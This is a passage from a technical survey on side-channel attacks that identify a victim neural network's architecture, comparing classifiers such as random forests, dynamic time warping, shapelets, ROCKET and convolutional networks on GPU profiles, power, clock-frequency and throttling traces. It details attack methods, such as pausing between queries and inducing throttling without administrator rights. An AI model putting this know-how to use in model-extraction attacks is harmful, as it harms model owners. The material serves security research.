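In the full experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded 50 observations of each of 13 networks on a computer with an Intel i7 processor. Each of the 650 observations had eight features: the counts above and those of softmax, max-pooling, merge and bias operations. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, testing on each fifth of the data in turn after training on the rest. They emphasise that the best tree reached 100% accuracy, but the average was 90.46%, or 62 errors in 650 predictions. The average is the better estimate of an attack's accuracy because an attacker cannot pick the tree that happens to do best on the victim.

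Trees that identified only which of five families a network belonged to had an average accuracy of 99.38%. Trees that distinguished the members of a single family averaged between 98.67% and 100%. An attacker who identified the family first and then the member would be right about 98% of the time if the errors are independent, well above the 90.46% for a single tree. A single tree could in principle contain the same tests, so the gap may come from how the researchers grew it, for example with a limit on its size. Lomet and colleagues likewise got better accuracy from separate classifiers for an accelerator's parallelism and number format than from one classifier for all combinations.

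The counts were sometimes very inaccurate. On average, the attack counted 62.9 ReLU layers in InceptionV3, which has 76, and 98.7 merge operations in ResNet-101, which has 32. These errors would mislead someone who compared the counts with the published designs. They affect a trained tree less, because its thresholds are learned from the observed counts and still work if the errors are similar each time.

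### Random forests

A single tree is unstable because changing a few training traces may change the first test and, with it, everything below. A random forest trains many trees, often hundreds, and predicts the label with the most votes. If three classifiers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right 89.6% of the time. Voting would gain nothing if the classifiers were identical, so a random forest uses randomness in training to make its trees differ.

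One source of randomness is the bootstrap sample. Each tree trains on *n* traces drawn at random with replacement from the *n* in the training set, so some appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. The omitted traces can serve as a test set for that tree. The other source is that each split considers only a random subset of the features, typically the square root of their number (about 22 of 473). This prevents one strong feature from dominating the first splits of every tree.

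A forest can also rank features by importance. One measure of importance is the total reduction in impurity (entropy or a similar quantity) at all the splits that use the feature. Another is the drop in accuracy when the feature's values are shuffled among the traces. Both can understate the importance of correlated features, because the trees can get the shared information from either one. Correlation also complicates Hong and colleagues' ranking by mutual information, which measures how much one feature reveals about the label. ReLU, merge and convolution counts scored almost the same (0.26, 0.25 and 0.25). In most of the 13 networks, however, the numbers of ReLU and convolution layers are close, so high scores for these two counts do not mean that the second adds much to the first.

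The classifiers respond differently to the problems that are common in side-channel data:

| Classifier | Few traces | Many correlated features | Different scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Usable with a penalty on large weights | Predictions may stay stable, but single weights become hard to interpret | Needs rescaling |
| Nearest neighbours | One trace per network can suffice if runs are nearly identical | Duplicated information counts repeatedly in the distance | Needs rescaling |
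| SVM | Often works well, but depends on *C* and the kernel | Tolerates many features; a Gaussian kernel has the same distance problem as nearest neighbours | Needs rescaling |
| Decision tree | Unstable | Uses one feature of a similar group and may ignore the others | Unaffected |
| Random forest | More stable than one tree | Spreads its splits and importance over the group | Unaffected |

Trees and forests are unaffected by scale because each split depends only on the order of a feature's values. Changing milliwatts to watts changes the threshold but not which traces fall on each side of it.

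### Identifying 36 networks from GPU totals

O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2023), in *EZClone*, tested several of these methods on all 36 image architectures then available in torchvision, PyTorch's image library. They collected the same kind of totals from a Quadro RTX 8000 GPU with nvprof, an NVIDIA profiling tool. The GPU functions that nvprof lists are called kernels, but they are unrelated to the kernels of an SVM or a convolution. The researchers collected 50 profiles per network, 1,800 in total, each with 473 features, and used 75% for training and 25% for testing. They later expanded this work with two colleagues into *InferNet*, whose 2026 version covers 90 networks.

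The random forest identified every test profile. Logistic regression reached 99.1% accuracy and nearest neighbours 96.0%; chance accuracy is 2.8%. AdaBoost also combines trees, but it trains them one after another, giving more weight to the examples that earlier trees got wrong. It reached only 41.1%. A likely reason is that its usual implementation gives each tree a single split, so each tree can predict at most two of the 36 networks.

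The researchers then looked for the fewest features the classifiers needed. They excluded kernels for memory management, which left 230 kernel features, and ranked these with recursive feature elimination, which repeatedly trains a model and removes the least important features. The random forest, nearest neighbours and two other classifiers matched their earlier accuracy with only three features. These features were the total time in a kernel that compares tensors (arrays of numbers), the average time per call of a batch-normalisation kernel, and the total time in a convolution kernel.

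O'Brien Weiss and colleagues had looked at the test accuracy when deciding which group of features to rank, so their second test is more convincing. In that test, the training profiles came from networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 output classes, and the test profiles came from the same architectures trained on CIFAR-10, which has 10. Every accuracy they report for this test is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests that it used one profile per architecture. The table includes nearest centroid, which assigns a profile to the network whose average training profile is closest.

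| Classifier | 3 features | 25 features | 230 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 41.6% | 100% | 55.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Nearest centroid | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Random forest | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The drop at 230 features shows how irrelevant features can reduce accuracy. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues attribute it to the smaller final layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, which changes some of the kernel times but not the top three. The distance-based methods include every changed feature in their calculations, while most splits in the forest can use features that still separate the networks.

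With three features, flat boundaries are enough to separate the networks, since nearest centroid has flat boundaries and made no errors. Logistic regression also has flat boundaries, so some set of weights would have let it classify every profile correctly, but training did not find those weights and its accuracy was 41.6%. Accuracy on the training data was only 40.0%, so the problem was not overfitting. The penalty on large weights may be responsible, since separating 36 networks in a small three-dimensional space requires the scores to change steeply.

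With the best 25 features, training on one profile per network gave the same accuracy as training on 38 for every classifier except logistic regression and AdaBoost. Using one profile per network reduces the time for collecting profiles from about 17 hours to less than 30 minutes. Repeated runs of the same network must have been almost identical, so the 1,800 profiles provide much less evidence than 1,800 independent ones would. The experiment tested 36 architectures on a GPU that was running nothing else.

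### Learned thresholds and hand-written rules

An attacker can also write the tests by hand. Jha, Mittal and colleagues (2020) did this in *DeepPeep* for 15 compact image networks in six groups, running in Caffe on two NVIDIA GPUs. Their main features are the shares of the profile taken up by three matrix-multiplication kernels. Two of these kernels multiply a matrix by a vector, and together they account for about 90% of the profile in MobileNets, 75% in ShuffleNets, 22% in DenseNet-121 and almost nothing in SqueezeNets. If the three shares total less than 10%, the network belongs to the SqueezeNet or Inception group, and if they total less than 1%, it must be either SqueezeNet or GoogLeNet. Other rules use memory, energy and timing at several batch sizes (the number of images processed together). For instance, memory use grows much faster with batch size in DenseNet than in SqueezeNext.

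An advantage of such rules is that each can be explained by the network's design. Jha and colleagues preferred them to machine learning partly because they had very few networks with each type of building block. *EZClone* avoids this problem by treating every architecture as its own class, so a classifier can learn a network's label from repeated profiles of that network alone. But repeated profiles of ResNet-50 provide little information about a ResNet that the attacker has never profiled, so the number of different networks still limits what a classifier can learn about unseen designs.

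O'Brien Weiss and colleagues object that *DeepPeep* needs measurements from the victim's training and cannot distinguish members of a family by kernel features alone. The first objection is correct, because *DeepPeep*'s rules use the time of the backward pass, the step in training that computes how to change the weights. The second holds for the two SqueezeNets, whose three kernel shares are all zero, but Jha and colleagues do use kernel shares to separate some SqueezeNext variants. They report that *DeepPeep* could not separate Inception-V2 from SE-BN-Inception. *InferNet*'s comparison of attacks lists *DeepPeep*'s accuracy as 100% on 15 networks, which is inconsistent with this failure.

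### When totals are enough

If three totals identify every test profile, adding the order of events cannot improve the accuracy on that test. The 36 architectures differ enough in how much of each operation they perform that the attacker doesn't need to know when they perform it, so a defender could not stop the attack by shuffling the order of operations. However, this result depends on the list of candidates. One of Xiang and colleagues' modified ResNet-50s has the same number of blocks as the original but moves two of them from the third stage to the second. The totals of the two networks could be very similar, and the experiments in *EZClone* did not include a pair like this.

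The most useful features can also change with the networks and software, so an attacker should expect to repeat the selection when these change. *InferNet* ranked the features again with more networks and newer software, and found a different top three. Two are the total and average time of one matrix-multiplication kernel, and dividing the total by the average gives the number of calls. The third is the total time of a kernel that combines partial results.

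Most importantly, the profiler labels these totals by operation, reporting time in convolution separately from time in batch normalisation, so the classifier has much less to interpret. With system signals alone, the random forest in *EZClone* identified 60.0% of the test profiles and nearest neighbours identified 47.1%. The forest's result was close to the 61.3% in *InferNet*. The forest needed data about individual functions to identify the remaining 40% of profiles.

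That access is a strong assumption because, as O'Brien Weiss and colleagues acknowledge, nvprof normally requires administrator rights. They argue that an attacker has these rights when a company delivers its network as an executable that runs on the customer's machine, or when the attacker administers the device. *InferNet* instead assumes an ordinary user on a system that leaves profiling open, for example through older NVIDIA software or a permissive configuration, and states that not all cloud platforms do so. In either case, nvprof can also record the order of the kernels, so an attacker with this access can use the sequence too.

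An attacker who controls the machine may not need a classifier. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues also replaced the PyTorch library with a version that had its built-in profiler switched on, and wrote a program that converts the profiler's record into PyTorch code for the victim's architecture. The program reconstructed all the PyTorch image networks without a list of candidates. A classifier is more useful to an attacker who can read only unlabelled signals such as power or clock frequency. Classifiers using simple averages of these signals confused many of the 36 networks with one another, and the order of the readings may still add information.

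## Classifiers built for time series: dynamic time warping, shapelets, interval forests and random convolutions

Time-series classifiers use the order of the readings in a trace. Dynamic time warping stretches two traces until they line up and measures the remaining difference. Shapelet methods search for a short pattern that only one network produces, interval forests summarise many sections of the trace, and random-convolution methods slide thousands of small filters along it. These methods come from general research on series such as heartbeats and motion-sensor readings, and only a handful of studies apply them to the traces of neural networks.

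### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) measures the distance between two series while allowing either one to be stretched locally in time. It pairs the samples of one series with those of the other, and a single sample may pair with several consecutive ones. A warping path is a list of these pairs that begins with the two first samples, ends with the two last samples and never steps backwards. *Fuzz'EMup* (2026), which compares electromagnetic traces of device firmware, states that a path between series of *n* and *m* samples has between max(*n*, *m*) and *n* + *m* − 1 pairs. The DTW distance is the smallest total difference between paired samples that any warping path gives.

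Two series of five samples already allow 321 paths, so trying them all soon becomes impossible. The standard method fills in a table instead. The cell *D*(*i*, *j*) holds the lowest cost of pairing the first *i* samples of a series *q* with the first *j* samples of a series *x*:

*D*(*i*, *j*) = (*q*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)² + min[*D*(*i* − 1, *j*), *D*(*i*, *j* − 1), *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1)]

The first cell, *D*(1, 1), is just the squared difference between the two first samples, and cells outside the table count as infinitely expensive. Each later cell adds its own squared difference to the cheapest of the three neighbours from which a path can arrive. The last cell holds the DTW distance. This is the table for the toy traces Q and A, two runs of the same network that begin one sample apart:

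| | A: 1 | A: 3 | A: 3 | A: 1 | A: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q: 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Q: 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Q: 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Q: 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Q: 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A path of zeros leads from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the distance from Q to A is 0. This path pairs Q's first two samples with A's first, the peaks with each other, and Q's last sample with A's last two. The distance from Q to B is 3, because each of B's three 2s differs by 1 from every value in Q. The distance from Q to C is 4. A nearest-neighbour classifier that uses DTW therefore picks A, the right network, whereas the one that used Euclidean distance picked B.

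However, the result for C is fragile because its entire distance from Q comes from the first pair, where C begins at 3 and Q at 1. If the recording of C had started one sample later, giving 1, 1, 3, 1, its distance from Q would also be 0. DTW corrects timing differences within a trace, but the distance it computes still depends on where the attacker cuts the ends.

The usual way to limit the stretching is a warping window, which allows *x*ⱼ to pair with *q*ᵢ only if |*i* − *j*| ≤ *w*. With *w* = 0 and traces of equal length, DTW is the same as squared Euclidean distance. A window of *w* = 1 is enough to give all three toy distances above. A narrow window prevents DTW from matching the start of one trace with the middle of another, and it reduces computation. Comparing two traces of 10,000 samples requires a table of 100 million cells, but with *w* = 100 only about 2 million need to be computed.

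Each comparison needs a new table, so classifying one victim trace against 600 training traces takes 600 tables, which is feasible for an attacker. Choosing *w* by cross-validation takes more computation, because it can require the distances between all 179,700 pairs of training traces for each candidate value.

### When stretching removes the evidence

Dynamic time warping (DTW) stretches traces to align them, which helps when timing differences come from the recording or from interference by other programs, but hurts when they come from the architecture. For example, the traces 1, 3, 1 and 1, 1, 3, 3, 1, 1 have a DTW distance of 0, although the second is twice as long. Only execution time separated the three DenseNets on the Jetson Nano, and DTW could hide part of that difference.

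DTW is still sensitive to the number of peaks. The distance between 1, 3, 1 and 1, 3, 1, 3, 1 is 4, because either the dip between the two peaks or the second peak has to pair with a sample that differs from it. A network that repeats a block more often should therefore remain distinguishable if the trace shows each repetition. Networks with the same layers but different widths are at greater risk of being confused with each other. Malan and colleagues measured four 28-layer versions of MobileNet-V1 that differ in the number of filters per layer. On a Raspberry Pi 4, the narrowest took 4.7 milliseconds per image and the widest took 27.9.

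An attacker can keep this information by giving the classifier the running time as an extra feature or by penalizing every stretch. The warping path is also useful. *PowerFuzz* (2026), which compares power traces from microcontroller programs, records the difference between the two sample positions at each step of the path. This offset stays nearly constant for two runs of the same instructions, but shifts steadily in one direction if the program takes another branch. In the toy example, the offset between Q and A rises only to 1, while the offset between 1, 3, 1 and 1, 1, 3, 3, 1, 1 climbs from 0 to 3, even though both pairs have a distance of 0.

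### DTW on ciphers and on neural networks

Researchers who attack ciphers use DTW both to classify traces and to prepare them for another classifier. In *Classify Directly*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) used it to recognise individual operations in power traces of public-key ciphers. Their method compares segments of different lengths directly, because making them equal in length could alter the signal. They report that it is at least as accurate as clustering methods and tolerates unstable clocks and random delays better.

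Golder, Das and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Approaches Towards Deep-Learning Based Cross-Device Power Side Channel Attack*, used DTW to prepare traces for a neural network. They recorded power traces from 30 microcontrollers running the AES cipher and trained the network to recover the first byte of the key. DTW aligned each trace with a reference trace, PCA reduced the aligned trace to components, and a fully connected network classified them. With misalignments of up to 50 samples, this procedure was at least 10.97% more accurate than a convolutional network.

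This second use is harder to apply to architectures. All of Golder and colleagues' traces came from the same cipher program, so any of them could serve as the reference. Candidate architectures run different layers for different lengths of time, and aligning all their traces with a single ResNet-50 trace would make the other networks' traces look more like ResNet-50's. An attacker would do better to compute the distance from the victim's trace to each candidate's traces separately.

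The evidence for doing so is thin. *Extracting Neural Network Models via Contention-Based Side Channel Attacks on Shared Memory* (Cieslewicz, 2022) applied DTW to traces from an NVIDIA Xavier AGX board, whose CPU and GPU share main memory. The attacking program copied data continuously on the CPU and measured its own speed, which fell whenever the network on the GPU used the memory. Cieslewicz compared traces of two randomly generated networks, one with 19 convolution and pooling layers and one with 17. The average DTW score was 0.027 or 0.028 between traces of the same network and 0.324 between traces of different networks, about twelve times as high.

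The gap is wide, but Cieslewicz used it to check that his traces were consistent, and his attack used a recurrent network. Averages do not show how often the nearest training trace would belong to the wrong network, and two random networks are easier to tell apart than two from the same family. No one appears to have published the accuracy of a DTW classifier on a realistic list of architectures.

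### Shapelets

DTW compares whole traces, so a long stretch in which two networks behave alike can outweigh a short one in which they differ. A shapelet is a short subsequence whose presence or absence in a trace separates the classes. To measure how well a shapelet *s* of length *L* matches a trace *x*, the classifier slides it along the trace and keeps the smallest distance:

*d*(*s*, *x*) = minⱼ Σₗ (*s*ₗ − *x*ⱼ₊ₗ₋₁)², with *l* running from 1 to *L*

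The shapelet 3, 3 occurs in both A and Q, so its distance from each is 0. The closest match in B is 2, 2, at a distance of 2. C contains 3, 1 and 1, 3, both at a distance of 4. A threshold of 1 on this feature separates network A from B and C, and correctly puts Q on A's side regardless of when the recording started.

Some subsequences of A work less well. The sequence 3, 1, 1 appears in both A and C, so it cannot separate them. It is also missing from Q because Q's recording ends too soon. Q's distance from this sequence is 4 and B's is 2, so Q looks less like A than B does. Patterns near the end of a trace are unreliable if the attacker cannot control where the recording stops.

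The classic search treats every subsequence of every training trace as a candidate. It computes each candidate's distance to all the traces, finds the distance threshold with the largest information gain, and keeps the best candidates. A trace's distances to these candidates can then serve as features for a decision tree, an SVM or any other classifier. The search is extremely slow. In 600 traces of 4,000 samples, there are about 2.3 million candidates of length 100 alone, and comparing them all with every trace takes about 550 trillion subtractions. With so many candidates, some will separate the classes in a small training set by chance.

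Newer methods learn shapelets instead of searching for them. *Generalizable and Interpretable RF Fingerprinting with Shapelet-Enhanced Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on identifying radio transmitters by their signals, distinguishes these learning-based methods from search-based ones. A learning-based method starts from initial shapelets and adjusts their values together with the classifier's weights, so the final shapelets need not occur in any recording. The paper also notes that people can inspect shapelets to understand a decision. In a neural network's side-channel trace, an analyst might recognise that a shapelet corresponds to a particular block of layers.

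Repeated blocks are a difficulty for shapelets. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 use the same kind of block, but the third stage has 6 of them in ResNet-50 and 23 in ResNet-101. A shapelet that matches one block has a small distance to both networks' traces, because the formula keeps only the best match and ignores the number of matches. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in traces of instruction timing, where simple pattern matching was insufficient because the same patterns could recur in several functions of a very long trace. As with DTW, there seems to be no published test of shapelets for architecture identification, so the case for them is theoretical.

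### Interval forests

A time series forest is a random forest that works on intervals of a trace. For each tree, the algorithm picks random intervals, such as samples 200 to 350. The number of intervals is often about the square root of the trace's length. The algorithm computes the mean, standard deviation and slope of the readings in each interval and trains the tree on these numbers. The random forest that recognised network families from memory readings on Jetson boards is a time series forest.

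Intervals keep some of the information about order that whole-trace features lose, so they can separate A from C. Over samples 2 to 4, A's mean is 2.33 and C's is 1.67. In a real trace, one interval might cover the time when the weights are loaded and another the late layers.

Interval features are sensitive to shifts because they refer to fixed positions. Over samples 3 and 4, the slope is −2 for A, 0 for B and +2 for C, which separates the three training traces. Q's slope there is 0, so a tree that relied on this feature would classify Q as B. The mean over samples 2 to 4 is less sensitive to shifts and is the same for Q and A. Averaging over a wide interval reduces the effect of a small shift, and a forest can learn to use wide intervals if the training traces include such shifts. If every training trace starts at the same moment, training does not favor features that are less sensitive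 to shifts.

### Random convolutions

ROCKET uses a large number of random patterns instead of searching for good ones. It slides small filters along the trace, as a convolutional layer does over an image, but it draws their weights at random and never trains them.

For example, a filter with the weights −1, 2, −1 responds strongly where a reading is higher than its neighbours. It gives 2, 2, −2 for A; 1, 0, 1 for B; −2, −2, 4 for C; and −2, 2, 2 for Q. Pooling then reduces each list to one or two numbers and drops the positions. The share of outputs above 1.5 is two thirds for A, zero for B, one third for C and two thirds for Q, so one filter and one threshold are enough to match Q with A despite the shift.

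A single random filter will rarely pick out a useful pattern, so the standard version of ROCKET uses 10,000. Each has a random length, random weights, a random threshold and a random dilation, which is the spacing between the readings it combines. Nine weights with a dilation of 1 cover nine consecutive readings, but with a dilation of 100 they span 801. The filters can therefore respond to brief spikes as well as to slow changes over most of a trace. For each filter, ROCKET keeps the maximum output and the share of outputs above the threshold, which makes 20,000 features. Only the last step, training a linear classifier such as logistic regression on these features, uses the labels.

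*MiniRocket* (Dempster, Schmidt and Webb, 2021) removes most of the randomness from ROCKET. It applies 84 fixed filters, each with six weights of −1 and three of 2, at several dilations. It takes its thresholds from the filters' outputs on training traces and keeps only the share of outputs above each threshold, which gives about 10,000 features in all. Dempster and colleagues report that it is up to 75 times faster than ROCKET on larger datasets.

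MiniRocket's weights sum to zero, so adding a constant to a whole trace leaves the outputs unchanged except near the ends. This makes it robust to a sensor whose baseline drifts, but weak at separating two networks that differ only in their steady power level. Unlike a shapelet's minimum distance, the share of outputs above a threshold also reflects how much of the trace a pattern fills, so it can distinguish a block that repeats 23 times from one that repeats 6 times. MiniRocket is harder to interpret than a shapelet classifier because each decision depends on thousands of small contributions.

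### Pauses that separate frequency traces

Malan and colleagues used MiniRocket with logistic regression to identify twelve image networks from a processor's clock frequency. In their scenario, the victim service runs on a small edge computer, accepts images and returns predictions. The attacker can query the service like any client and has also placed a program on the computer to read the clock frequency every 10 milliseconds.

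In Linux, a component called the governor sets the processor's frequency according to how busy the processor is. Earlier frequency attacks ran the target program in a continuous loop and recorded the frequency. When Malan and colleagues tried this with three networks of very different sizes, the traces overlapped. Inference is so demanding that the frequency quickly rose to its maximum and stayed there for every network, under all four governors they tested.

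They solved this by pausing between queries. The governor responds to average load, and a pause of fixed length lowers that average much more for a fast network than for a slow one. The table estimates the resulting average load from Malan and colleagues' measurements on a Jetson TX2 board. Each estimate is the network's inference time multiplied by its processor use, divided by the inference time plus the pause. The estimates don't account for inference slowing down at lower frequencies.

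| Pause | MobileNet-V1-0.25 (3.6 ms) | MobileNet-V1-1.0 (21.0 ms) | EfficientNet-lite4 (89.0 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 98% | 97% |
| 5 ms | 38% | 79% | 92% |
| 20 ms | 14% | 50% | 79% |
| 50 ms | 6% | 29% | 62% |
| 100 ms | 3% | 17% | 46% |

The estimated loads lie within 6 percentage points of one another without pauses, but range from 14% to 79% with a pause of 20 milliseconds. A single pause length may still not be enough, because the schedutil governor sets the frequency in proportion to 1.25 times the load, so loads of 79% and 92% both lead to roughly the maximum frequency. Malan and colleagues observed that the traces of MobileNet-V1-1.0 and EfficientNet-lite4 overlapped under this governor with a 5-millisecond pause and separated with longer ones. Their attack therefore runs four 10-second tests, with pauses of 5, 20, 50 and 100 milliseconds.

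They collected 50 traces per network for training and another 50 for testing, so each set has 600 traces. They trained a separate classifier for every combination of processor and governor, since the attacker's program can also report which governor is active. Chance accuracy is 8.3%.

| Processor | Governor | Time between governor updates | Accuracy | Top-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A72 (Raspberry Pi 4) | conservative | 10 ms | 99.7% | 100% |
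| A72 | ondemand | 10 ms | 99.0% | 100% |
| A72 | schedutil | 10 ms | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| A57 (Jetson TX2) | conservative | 300 ms | 83.5% | 97.3% |
| A57 | ondemand | 300 ms | 94.5% | 99.7% |
| A57 | schedutil | 0.5 ms | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| A57 | interactive | 20 ms | 92.3% | 99.8% |

Malan and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the update interval. The conservative governor moves the frequency one level at a time. On the A57, which has 12 levels, climbing from the lowest to the highest takes at least 3.3 seconds of a 10-second test. The governor also makes at most 33 updates per test, which limits how often the networks can produce different frequencies. On the A72, it makes up to 1,000.

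Most errors occurred between networks with similar speed and processor use. On the A72, the classifier confused MobileNet-V1-0.50 (9.7 milliseconds) with MobileNet-V3-small (10.2 milliseconds). On the A57, it confused MobileNet-V1-1.0 (21.0 milliseconds) with MobileNet-V3-large (20.3 milliseconds) under three of the four governors. Malan and colleagues count the three generations of MobileNet as separate families, so an attacker who wanted only the family would still get many of these cases wrong. The classifier seems to recognise how heavily a network loads the processor, and networks of different designs can have the same load.

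The exception is EfficientNet-lite3 and EfficientNet-lite4, which the classifier confused under the interactive governor, with an F1 of about 65% for each. They belong to the same family, but one takes 51 milliseconds and the other 89. This governor jumps to the maximum frequency when load rises and waits before lowering it, so it probably kept the frequency near the maximum for both. If so, the trace contained little information to distinguish them, and a better classifier could not have helped much.

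It is hard to say how much of the success is due to MiniRocket, because Malan and colleagues tested no other classifier on these traces. A random forest might do nearly as well with only four features, the average frequencies in the four tests. The attacker also learns how long the service takes to respond, and the study reports no test of response times alone. There is much clearer evidence that adding pauses to the trace collection helped, because the frequency plots overlap without pauses and separate with them.

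The victim in these tests was one of the boards used for profiling, and a single client sent the queries. *CPU-Auth* (2026) uses frequency traces to recognise individual devices. If such traces differ between devices, a classifier trained on the attacker's board may be less accurate on the victim's.

### Timing a program while the processor throttles

Software can stop a program from reading the clock frequency, but stopping it from timing itself is much harder. *Architectural Whispers* (Nazari, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that relies on this self-timing. The attacker runs a short loop of instructions on one core while the victim network runs on another. While the processor stays below its power limit, the loop takes the same time whichever network is running. When the processor exceeds the limit, it throttles, lowering the frequency of all its cores, and a network that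 draws more power slows the loop down more.

The attacker has to cause the throttling, either by lowering the power limit, which requires administrator rights, or without them by running a demanding program on at least two thirds of the idle cores until the processor reaches its normal limit. Nazari and colleagues used six loops with different arithmetic instructions and recorded 20,000 execution times for each, so every example consists of six parallel series. They scaled the times to between 0 and 1 and trained ROCKET with 3,000 random filters.

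Researchers might prefer ROCKET to DTW for series of this size because it requires far less computation. Without a warping window, DTW would have to fill about 7.7 trillion table cells to compare one new example with all 3,200 training examples. ROCKET's 3,000 filters would have to be evaluated at a total of about 60 million positions in a series of 20,000 readings.

The candidates were 20 networks from eight families, including image transformers and the language model BERT. There were 160 training examples and 40 test examples per network. These are the accuracies for three machines:

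| Target | Attacker's rights | Intel Xeon W-2135 | Intel Xeon E5-2650 v2 | AMD EPYC 7302 with GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Administrator | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Family | Ordinary user | 93% | 91% | 83% |
| Exact network | Administrator | 99% | 95% | 88% |
| Exact network | Ordinary user | 90% | 84% | 77% |

Nazari and colleagues report "up to 96%" accuracy on the families of known networks. This is roughly the average of the three administrator results (96.3%), and the best machine did better. The average for an ordinary user is 89%, which matters more for most attacks because an administrator on an unprotected machine could often copy the network's files instead. The administrator results may also be slightly optimistic, since Nazari and colleagues chose each machine's power limit by looking at the classifier's accuracy.

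Knowing the exact network, rather than only its family, can make an attack more effective. In a follow-up experiment, Nazari and colleagues attacked a ResNet-101 with adversarial examples. Examples built on random groups of other networks lowered its accuracy by 12% to 23%. Those built on other ResNets lowered it by 41%, and those built on ResNet-101 itself lowered it by 68%.

Nazari and colleagues also tested 11 networks that were not in the training set. The average accuracy by family was 90.7% for an administrator and 83.7% for an ordinary user. Some of these networks, including a ResNet-50 and a large ConvNeXt, differed from networks in the training set only in their weights. On the AMD machine, the classifier assigned the new ConvNeXt to its family in only 79% of cases, the lowest share of any family. The design had not changed, so the lower accuracy must come from something else, such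 as the weights, the software or changes in the machine between recordings.

### What general benchmarks suggest

Neither Malan and colleagues nor Nazari and colleagues compared their classifier with DTW, shapelets or an interval forest, so the only guidance on how these methods rank comes from other kinds of data. Researchers usually test them on the University of California, Riverside (UCR) archive of more than a hundred labelled time-series datasets. Dempster and colleagues say ROCKET reaches state-of-the-art accuracy with a fraction of the computation most rivals require. The radio-transmitter paper describes DTW as slower than shapelets and often less accurate.

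*HIT-ROCKET*, a 2025 variant of ROCKET, replaces the random filters with rows of a Hadamard matrix, a regular pattern of +1 and −1. It reports an F1 score at least 5% higher than ROCKET's on the UCR datasets tested, and half the training time of MiniRocket. These gains need independent confirmation because developers tend to choose settings that suit their own method.

A ranking on the archive may not hold for side-channel traces. Most of the archive's series have fewer than a thousand samples, compared with 20,000 per loop in Nazari and colleagues' data. Many are also already cut and aligned, which removes the problem that DTW is meant to solve. Results on these datasets can therefore understate DTW's value to an attacker who has no start signal, and overstate the value of an interval forest, which relies on events happening at fixed positions.

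## Fully connected and convolutional networks that classify whole traces

ROCKET draws its filters at random and trains only the linear classifier that follows them, whereas a neural network can also learn its filters from the labelled traces. An attack that uses such a network involves two neural networks, the victim and the attacker's classifier, which may contain the same types of layer.

### Fully connected classifiers

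A fully connected classifier takes a trace with a fixed number of samples, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. Between input and output it has a hidden layer. Each unit in this layer multiplies every sample by its own weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a non-linear function such as ReLU:

*h*ⱼ = ReLU(Σᵢ *w*ⱼᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)

A second set of weights combines the hidden values into one score per candidate network, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Without the hidden layer, the classifier would be logistic regression. The hidden layer allows curved boundaries between the candidates.

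Training starts from random weights. The training program measures the error on each trace with the cross-entropy loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives the correct network. The loss is 0.11 if *p* is 90% and 2.3 if *p* is 10%. The program calculates how the loss would change with each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this for many epochs, or passes through the training traces.

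Two hidden units are enough to classify the toy traces A = 1, 3, 3, 1, 1; B = 1, 2, 2, 2, 1; and C = 3, 1, 1, 3, 1. The first unit computes ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₄) and the second computes ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₂). The score for A is twice the first unit's value, the score for C is twice the second's, and the score for B is always 2. Trace A then gets scores of 4 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, which softmax converts to probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. The classifier also identifies B and C correctly, with probabilities of 79% and 87%.

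The classifier misidentifies Q = 1, 1, 3, 3, 1, the delayed run of network A. Q has the same second and fourth samples as C, so the classifier gives C a probability of 87% and A less than 2%. Each weight applies to one position in the trace, so learning a pattern at one position doesn't help the classifier recognize it at the next. An attacker can add shifted copies of the traces to the training set, but the classifier then has to learn the pattern separately at each position.

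A fully connected network also needs many weights to classify real traces. If each trace has 10,000 samples and the first layer has 100 hidden units, that layer alone has 1,000,000 weights, whereas Malan and colleagues trained on 600 traces. Many different sets of weights would fit so few traces perfectly, and some of them would rely on noise.

A larger classifier may not help. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) tries to identify which of 50 words a language model is producing. On raw traces, neither a fully connected network with 1.16 billion parameters nor wider and deeper convolutional networks improved accuracy. A different input format raised it sharply, so the traces contained information that could identify the words. The study's classifier reached 89.0% with 250 training traces per word and 93.8% with 500, but doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 added only 0.8 percentage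 points.

### Convolution and pooling

A one-dimensional convolutional network slides small filters along the trace and uses the same weights at every position. A hundred filters of width 9 have only 900 weights, however long the trace is. Training adjusts these weights together with the rest of the network, so the filters come to respond to patterns that distinguish the candidate architectures.

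For example, a filter of width 2 with weights of 1 and 1 and a constant of −5 gives a positive output only where two neighbouring samples add up to more than 5. It acts much like the shapelet 3, 3. Max-pooling then keeps the largest output in each group of neighbours:

| Trace | Filter output after ReLU | Maximum of each pair | Maximum of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| A | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
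| B | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A one-sample delay in the trace delays the filter's output by one sample. Pooling over the whole output removes this difference, so Q matches A, but pooling over pairs does not, because the delay moves the peak from the first pair to the second. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (Etim, Erol and Szefer, 2026) describes the features that pooling helps to extract as "rotationally and positionally invariant". With small pooling groups, they are invariant only to shifts that keep a peak inside its group.

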